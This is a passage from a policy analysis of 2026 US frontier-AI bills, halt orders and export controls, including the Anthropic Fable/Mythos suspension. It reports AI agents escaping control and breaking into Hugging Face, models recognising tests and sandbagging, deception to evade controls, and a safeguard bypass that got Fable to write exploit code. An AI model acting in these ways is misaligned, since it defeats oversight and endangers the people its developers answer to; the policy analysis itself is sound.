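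Anthropic's draft bill has a similar 72-hour duty, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. According to Baker Botts, the only grounds would be a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A president has less influence over a judge than over a cabinet secretary. But few judges could assess a disputed safety test quickly, and the developer would know far more about the model than the government's lawyers would.

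Trahan's November revision of the bill would require developers to report more about safety incidents, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI with few people involved, and let auditors examine it. Until the full text appears, it is unclear whether the benefits standard would remain or whether officials would be able to act before a risk was imminent.

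### Government testers

The SAFE AI Act would rely more on government staff than on private assessors. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding safety standards and limit the growth of models' capabilities. In their November announcement, from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors also promised civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. Maloy said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. That wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence does, although the bill doesn't require one.

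Evaluators inside a company could follow a model through training and would not depend on what the developer chose to send them. They could talk to the engineers who built it and find out whether staff had raised doubts. Bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years, and may hope for a job there, could come to share the company's view of what is safe. Rotating them between companies would help, although they would need time to learn each new company's systems.

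Binding standards would remove one of the FRONTIER Act's weaknesses, since a company could not loosen them before a release. Limits on capability growth are more ambitious and harder to write. A regulator would need a scale to measure growth, and a model can improve sharply at hacking but barely at biology. Separate limits for each dangerous ability would be more practical than a single limit on general ability, which would also slow useful work such as medical research.

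Under a related outline for legislation from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. His company would therefore lose less than its rivals if the law required such delays, which may help explain his support, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

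Most duties in the SAFE AI Act would begin 18 months after enactment. A new regulator needs time to hire testers and write standards, but several generations of models could appear in that time, given that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones on AISI's short hacking tasks. Congress could start the simplest duties earlier, such as telling the regulator about a planned release and giving its staff access to the model.

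The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would place testing at the Energy Department. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has supercomputers and staff with security clearances. Those resources equip it well for tests that involve weapons secrets, which a private assessor would need its own clearances to run. They help less in judging whether a model would deceive its developer, which AI companies and a few research groups know more about.

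This bill is the closest to a licence of those in the table, because a developer could not deploy a model until it had met the programme's criteria. How strict the bill would be depends on those criteria. A dangerous model could still be released if the department required only that developers take part and hand over information, but requiring a pass on every test could let a slow laboratory delay releases for months.

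A group of Senate Democrats proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model, but opponents blocked it in September 2026. S.5616 allows 90 days for a review. Forty-five days would be enough to run a model through many simulated cyberattacks, which need only computers and a few specialists. It would be too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like the 2025 study of novices, so the board would have to rely on written biology tests.

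### New York's lost ban

New York came close to enacting an earlier version of its RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No agency would have tested the models, so each developer would have had to judge the risk itself, knowing that the state could later take it to court.

The final law does not include that ban. New York's act now resembles the California and Illinois laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam. Companies in these states will have to publish their plans and report serious incidents, but the laws don't require models to pass a government test before release.

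A general ban of this kind applies from the first day, needs no new testers, and doesn't become outdated when a test does. It would discourage a careful company with a lot to lose, but it works less well on an overconfident developer, because a court would usually decide what was unreasonable after the harm occurred.

The FRONTIER Act might leave room for states to try again, because the July text bars new state obligations only on transparency, outside checks and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Read literally, the bill would allow a state to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, although developers would surely challenge the ban.

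### How reliable the tests are

A government that blocks a model based on a test needs to know how often the test is wrong. Nobody has good error rates for the tests these bills would rely on.

Even a fairly good test would leave officials with hard decisions. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag eight dangerous models and nine safe ones, and miss two dangerous ones. If the regulator blocked every flagged model, more than half of the models it blocked would be safe, and developers would argue this in court. The regulator should therefore use a cheap test to choose models for closer study, and block release only after a second, different test supports the first.

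Clean results are also weaker evidence than they look. If a hosted model's filter stops all 1,000 attempts in a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million attempts after release would produce about 3,000 failures. Testers also choose their attempts in advance, while attackers keep trying new ones. A developer that hosts its model can repair the filter when an attack succeeds, so a moderately reliable test may be good enough for hosted access, but not for publishing weights.

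Some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Later models may well do better.

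Recognising a test is harmless in itself, but a model that behaves better when tested could pass and then act differently in use. It could also deliberately do badly when testers measure a dangerous skill. Training the model further on that skill, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can bring out some ability it didn't show at first. Testers can also study records of the model's ordinary work, which is harder for it to mistake for a test. Evaluators inside a company could do this before release, so test recognition strengthens the case for the SAFE AI Act's approach.

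The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a model that used deception to get around their controls, but only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The exception makes sense, since researchers provoke such behaviour deliberately and would otherwise have to report it constantly. But it means the Under Secretary might first learn of deception found in such a test from an IVO's six-monthly report.

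Money could bias the assessments too. The bill prohibits paying the annual auditor a fee that depends on the result, but leaves the IVO's conflicts of interest to regulation. The bill's highest tier might contain only about five companies, so an IVO that lost one client could lose a fifth of the market. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

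The Foundation for American Innovation expects competition to keep IVOs rigorous, because no developer would want one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and because the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a biased one. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. Reputation seems a weaker safeguard than the threat of losing a licence, because developers prefer assessors who are quick and cheap, and neither quality makes an assessor more likely to find a serious fault.

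Victims could do little to discipline a careless IVO. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, few firms might take on the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. Congress could keep the protection and still remove developers' influence over IVOs by having the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVOs from a fee on the industry.

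There may also be too few competent assessors at first. ARI argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it until one develops. OpenAI's June blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The Foundation for American Innovation also wants the government to have a strong in-house ability to measure models. Given this agreement, funding CAISI looks like the easiest part of any compromise.

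A test just before release cannot prevent harm that a model causes earlier, while its developer is using or testing it. The FRONTIER Act's transparency report, which is tied to deployment, would come too late in a case like the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents, because the bill counts a model as deployed only when it is made available to third parties.

Other parts of the bill do cover internal use. IVOs would have to assess it, and large developers would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of its risks every three months. But a company could start using a new model the day after sending a summary, and the model could write code for its successor for most of the next three months before the government heard about it. Amodei's outline would put the risk assessment earlier, before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and might add a wait of 60 to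 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one.

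## Orders to stop a model already in use

A model can do well in every test and still be dangerous after release, because users find methods testers never tried. A halt order is a government or court order to suspend, slow or withdraw a model. The White House did much the same thing in June 2026 by forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, but Congress has never set the conditions for such a step. Several proposals would do so, though they suit models that run on a developer's own servers much better than models anyone can download.

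### What an order can stop

A developer can switch off a hosted model quickly. That also stops the AI agents built on it, since they call the model at each step of a task.

Few situations call for a complete shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large companies to be able to cut off one account, one pattern of use or all users, and to shut a model down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. For example, if criminals were using a model to attack power companies, its developer might disable its hacking tools while hospitals kept using it to summarise records.

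The July House text of the FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's training or internal use, or restrict it to certain people, purposes or means of access. The bill counts making a model available for copying as deployment, so the Secretary could order a developer to take down a download page. The ban proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would go furthest. Companies that broke it could have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

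A sudden halt can itself cause harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. The possibility of a halt also worries foreign customers. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that, after the White House restricted new models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch".

The table compares who could issue an order. "Not confirmed" means that a proposal may well settle the point.

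| Proposal | Who decides | Finding required | Review | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court | No end date |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing in the department; court only after a final order | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
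| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Serious and immediate danger | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Federal government, with a role for the courts | Model is unsafe; exact test unsettled | Challenge in federal court | Not confirmed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent danger above a casualty or damage threshold | A judge decides before any suspension | Not confirmed |

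### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would define a "covered incident" as one in which a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides an ability or action from monitoring, escapes its operator's control, or acts in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

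A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a response in proportion to the danger. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and warn users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

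In fifteen days, an agent could attack many companies before Homeland Security heard about the first attack. The Secretary also could not act on a test result alone. If new tests showed that a released model could guide a novice through making a virus, the Secretary would probably have to wait until someone had used it and people had died.

The trigger is very broad in another respect, because the bill counts a model as out of control if it pursues, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that covers an AI office assistant that deletes files to finish a job sooner. The proportionality requirement should rule out a shutdown over a few deleted files, but companies might have to report thousands of such faults.

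Even so, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Covered incidents must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the attack began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers, but it would still have to explain how an unreleased model met a definition that covers only systems a company offers to others. Congress could settle both points by extending the bill to internal use and to any test that affects outside systems.

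The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily income of a company that earns $500 million a year from a model, the lowest figure the bill covers. But a company earning $20 billion a year from one would take in about $55 million a day, so it would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. Homeland Security could ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would be a more serious threat to such a company.

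Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, and Senator Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. High cost and revenue thresholds like those in Lieu's bill would mostly address this concern. Kennedy's approach gives a president no shutdown power to misuse, but it relies on a company to switch off its main source of income while its rivals keep selling.

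### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before anyone was hurt. The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate.

If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. The department would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and would bear the burden of proof. The order would lapse by 15 April. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would need to issue a final order by then, with written facts and reasons. That order would last 90 days, until mid-July, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could apply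 at any time to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

These deadlines protect developers better than an order with no end date would, but no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The government could therefore repeat its three-week suspension of Anthropic's models without a judge examining the evidence. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Congress could still allow orders to take effect quickly and let the same court hear an urgent challenge within the first week.

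The bill would also protect companies by making its emergency section the only lawful means for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. That would rule out informal pressure from the White House on those grounds. An administration could still give a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets or enforcing export rules, and a court would then have to decide whether that reason was genuine.

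Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, half the maximum in Lieu's bill. But anyone who did so wilfully could also go to prison for up to ten years, which an executive at a very rich company would probably fear more than the fine.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would not begin for 18 months. If the bill's emergency power took effect immediately, officials could use it during that period, but they would have to judge a model before the bill's evaluators and standards were in place.

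### Orders that involve a judge

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar considered a larger role for the courts. Their bill would give developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters reported on 11 September that they had not agreed how far the government's power would extend.

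By then the talks had already run into a dispute over how far the bill should go, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had raised concerns in public, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill at the end of September. Cruz, who chairs the committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

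Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would first need approval from a federal judge in Washington. According to Business Today's account of Politico's report, the draft would bar every other federal agency or officer from halting a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule after the June suspension, but it would also protect a smaller company without political connections to the White House.

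Going to court first need not take long, since American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before the other side has answered. But a judge who has to decide that fast will probably rely heavily on the government's account of the danger. Surveillance law offers a possible compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general may begin wiretapping a suspected foreign agent and then has seven days to apply to a court. An AI law could similarly let the Commerce Secretary suspend a hosted model at once but require a judge's approval within a week, which would give both sides time to present evidence.

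### Copies that no order can recall

All of these powers depend on somebody being able to switch the model off. Nobody can do that once the weights are published, because copies run on machines the developer does not control. A court order to shut the model down would therefore be useless, and fining the developer for failing to comply would not stop any of the copies.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill from state Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed the means to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers objected that nobody could shut down copies on other people's machines. If the duty extended to those copies, it would have effectively banned developers from publishing a covered model's weights, however safe the model was.

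Legislators amended the bill to meet the objection. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defines a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model and the copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer". A company might publish a model that 5,000 people download before researchers find that it could cripple a city's water supply. Under this definition, the company could comply fully by stopping all its own copies, even if the 5,000 downloaded copies kept running.

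The amendment was still the right choice, because the original duty would have banned publication without any debate on whether to ban it. SB 1047 also dealt with published weights before their release, when the law could have some effect. A developer would have had to assess how other people might modify the model, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become a developer with a separate shutdown duty, though very few people who download a model spend that much on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

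The federal bills have the same gap. Lieu's bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only published weights might fall outside it. CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes Lieu tying the bill's urgency to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", which explains its focus on hosted models. Homeland Security would have to update the bill's definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available. These updates could extend the law to more developers, but those developers would still have no control over other people's computers.

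The FRONTIER Act appears to go further. An emergency order would normally apply to every modified version of a model, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged ones, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A university that had downloaded the weights on its own could keep using them. The Secretary would also have to lift an order once the developer's own activity no longer posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that this was true as soon as enough other people had copies, because suspending its service would then achieve nothing.

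Congress could extend orders to hosting companies, whether or not they work with the developer. Very large models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through such companies even when the weights are free to download. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. An order to the main American hosts would sharply cut casual use. It would do much less against criminals, who could rent eight suitable chips for about $16 an hour, at the price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A cloud provider that only rents out chips may not know which model a customer is running. Criminals could also use a host abroad.

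A law could instead forbid people to keep a banned model, but officials would have to find the copies to enforce it, and a copy on a disconnected hard drive leaves no trace online. The same problem would arise if someone stole the weights, or if a model copied itself to outside servers before anyone gave the order to stop it.

### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let officials halt a model only if it might cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could act before any of that harm occurred. Lieu's bill sets lower thresholds, 10 deaths or $100 million, but they apply to harm that has already happened.

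Supporters of a high threshold for shutdown orders want to protect companies and their customers from arbitrary decisions. In 2026 the White House held back models on criteria it had not published, and a vague power over "unsafe" models would give a president statutory authority to do the same. If the threshold were specific, a judge could check whether an order met it. It would also help protect users from mistaken shutdowns, which do more harm as more hospitals, banks and software companies depend on a model.

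The main objection is that the evidence may arrive too late. An agent can break into many networks in an hour, and people infected with an engineered virus might not fall ill for days. Business Today noted that none of the recent incidents involving AI agents had caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in destruction. A government that could act only on dangers of that size might have had to let the Hugging Face break-in continue, unless it could show that much worse was about to follow.

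The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk makes this harder by requiring the harm to arise from "a single incident". If criminals used a model in 200 attacks on hospitals, each causing $20 million in damage, the total would be $4 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. Counting attacks that use the same model and method as one incident would solve this problem.

The two texts also differ on what has to be imminent. Anthropic's draft requires a "foreseeable and imminent danger" of harm on that scale. The FRONTIER Act requires a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which could include a risk that already exists even if the disaster might be months away. On that reading, the Commerce Secretary could act quite early. Developers would argue for the narrower meaning, that the disaster itself must be close, and the sponsors should settle the question before a court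 has to.

Setting one threshold for every kind of order is probably a mistake, because a short pause costs far less than a long ban. The model in the earlier example brings its users $20 billion in benefits a year and might contribute to a $500 billion disaster. Suspending it for a week would cost users about $380 million, which is worthwhile if the pause lowers the chance of the disaster by at least 0.08 percentage points. Suspending it for a year would be worthwhile only if that lowered the chance by at least 4 percentage points. A law could let officials pause a hosted model for a few days on fairly weak evidence and require much stronger evidence to extend the pause. It would also have to stop them from repeating the pause on the same facts, as the FRONTIER Act does for provisional orders.

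## Keeping models from foreign adversaries: export controls, theft and copying

The Trump administration used export law to stop Anthropic's models in June 2026 because Congress had never given it the power to order a halt. Export controls are meant to keep goods and know-how with military uses away from hostile states. They suit model weights fairly well, since a developer can send weights abroad like any other file. They suit hosted access much less well, and they can't stop theft because they rely on exporters applying for licences.

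### How export law applies to a model

The main export rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau's list of controlled items covers physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, the customer and how the customer plans to use the item. For example, a company can ship an ordinary laptop to France without a licence but needs one to send an advanced AI chip to China.

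Releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States legally counts as an export to the employee's own country, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents. A control on model weights could therefore affect an engineer on a work visa who handles them in San Francisco.

The bureau can also act against one company without changing the list, by sending it a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as a fairly regular way to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before the bureau issues a public rule.

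The regulations exclude software and technology that the owner has published, for example by posting it for anyone to download. If model weights were on the control list, a developer might therefore need a licence to send them privately to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them publicly. The exclusion makes sense for scientific papers, but for a dangerous model it restricts private transfers more tightly than publication, even though publication is riskier.

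### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The larger hypothetical model in the discussion of thresholds, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would have been just above that threshold.

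A developer would have needed a licence to send covered weights to most of the world. An exception allowed transfers to companies based in 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan. A developer could have installed a private copy at a German carmaker without a licence, but would generally have needed one to do the same for an Indian carmaker. Both carmakers could have used the model on the developer's servers, because neither would have received the weights.

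The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, however much computing power its training had used. This avoided restrictions that would have achieved nothing, but it also let foreign publishers reduce the rule's coverage, since each strong open-weight release from China would have freed more American models from control.

Most of the opposition was to another part of the rule, which limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the whole rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". That removed the only entry on the control list written for model weights, so officials had no listed item to cite when they wanted to restrict a particular model 13 months later.

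### The ENFORCE Act and the Hawley bill

Representative Michael McCaul's 2024 ENFORCE Act would have amended the export statute to let the Commerce Department control AI systems that pose a serious risk to national security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The department could also have required Americans to get a licence before helping foreigners build such systems, even if they transferred no files. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, but it lapsed without a vote by the full House.

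The act would have settled whether an AI system can be a controlled item, but it would not have fully defined what counts as exporting one. Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) supported it on condition that Congress clarified the text to avoid loopholes from published weights. The institute campaigns for strict AI regulation, and the problem it identified is real, because a developer refused a licence to send weights to one foreign customer could post them online instead. But closing that loophole would mean requiring a licence to publish weights, which courts might treat as a restriction on speech.

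Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act applies only to China but restricts much more. He introduced it in January 2025, days after a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors. It would ban AI exports to and imports from China, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint research with Chinese institutions. The criminal penalties come from export law, which sets a maximum of 20 years in prison.

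The bill sets no threshold for computing power or capability, so it treats a spam filter much like a frontier model. The research ban could apply to a doctoral student who works with a colleague in Beijing on software to detect tumours. The import ban could make it a crime to download a Chinese open-weight model, which would not keep American models out of China. A narrower bill could ban only transfers of weights for models above a set level of danger. That would give officials a clear legal basis for the most important control without punishing people who pose no risk.

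### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

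The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone worldwide.

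Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any faults. The company argued that no frontier model could be released if the same standard applied to every developer. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government that weekend to lift the restrictions.

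Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For a few days, the listed organisations could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer Fable 5. A tiered licence could produce the same result, since vetted users are less likely than the public to misuse a model. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

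In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless coding requests. A statute could have imposed similar duties on Anthropic's competitors.

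#### The government's defence

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner showed officials that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and the method made a cyber weapon operable. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the government reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort.

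Anthropic disputes how serious the fault was. It later reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write code to exploit one of the flaws. If these results are right, foreign governments could get elsewhere almost everything the order denied them. However, Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence. The claim that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong also comes from Anthropic.

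A better argument for the government is that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. A small gap in Fable's safeguards might have led to a larger one, and officials couldn't have known within hours how serious the problem was. This supports a pause of several days while testers investigated, but it is a weaker reason for a pause of 18 days unless the tests kept finding new problems.

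It also differs from the reason in the letter, where Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Gizmodo, he did not mention cybersecurity. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That fear would fit the letter better, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter.

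### Whether access is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports that may support military intelligence in certain countries. The other lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power before.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first power a strange match for the letter, because the power concerns a defined group of countries and the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. The second power raises a procedural problem. Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, wrote on 18 June to ask whether the department had carried out the public notice and consultation that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other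 models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access.

A person who uses a hosted model may not receive anything that the law controls, since the weights stay with the developer. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as its release, and it has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. On that view, the department had no authority over an ordinary foreign user in Boston, though it might have authority over an Anthropic engineer who worked with the weights.

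The government could argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to handing it over, because access allows distillation. Harvard Law Review counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, which is converted into object code for a computer to run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though someone could laboriously work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release.

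The comparison supports Anthropic's position but isn't conclusive, because distillation is now a cheap, common way to transfer a model's abilities, while reconstructing source code is slow. Still, a regulator that wants to treat the two differently should change its rule openly rather than stretch the meaning of "release" in a private letter.

Rozenshtein suggests another basis. Some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use restricted hacking tools. This could justify blocking those answers, but nearly all of a model's answers are harmless, so a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that filters didn't work.

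Rozenshtein notes that weights are the clearest case, but controlling them has drawbacks. For a hosted model, the control would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be the researchers best able to fix the fault. In the longer run, foreign specialists might choose to work in another country.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of controlled American technology from abroad. Rozenshtein treats the vote as a sign that existing law doesn't cover such use. If the Senate also passed the act, it would remove much of the doubt about whether export controls cover users in other countries. Officials would still have to show that a given model was controlled technology, and companies with millions of customers would still find a nationality test hard to apply.

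A private company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. The legal question will matter even if Congress passes one of the frontier safety bills. Lutnick's stated reason was military intelligence use, and the FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency action concern only catastrophic risk, so they might not apply to a similar letter. The sponsors could prevent this by requiring the emergency procedure for any federal order that stops general access to a hosted model.

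### The GPT-5.6 preview and the licensing claim

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos. It had planned a general release, but the government asked it to start with a small group. About 20 partners took part, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026).

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. Fortune (2026) described them as approved by the government, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government they were taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", which suggests the government did more than receive a list of names. The company also warned that such a process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

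CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public release for 9 July, as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported. The preview had lasted 13 days, compared with the 90-day review in S.5616, and that speed counts in the administration's favour.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them, without authority from Congress. It points out that the president's June executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic ten days after the order. Lutnick later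 said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

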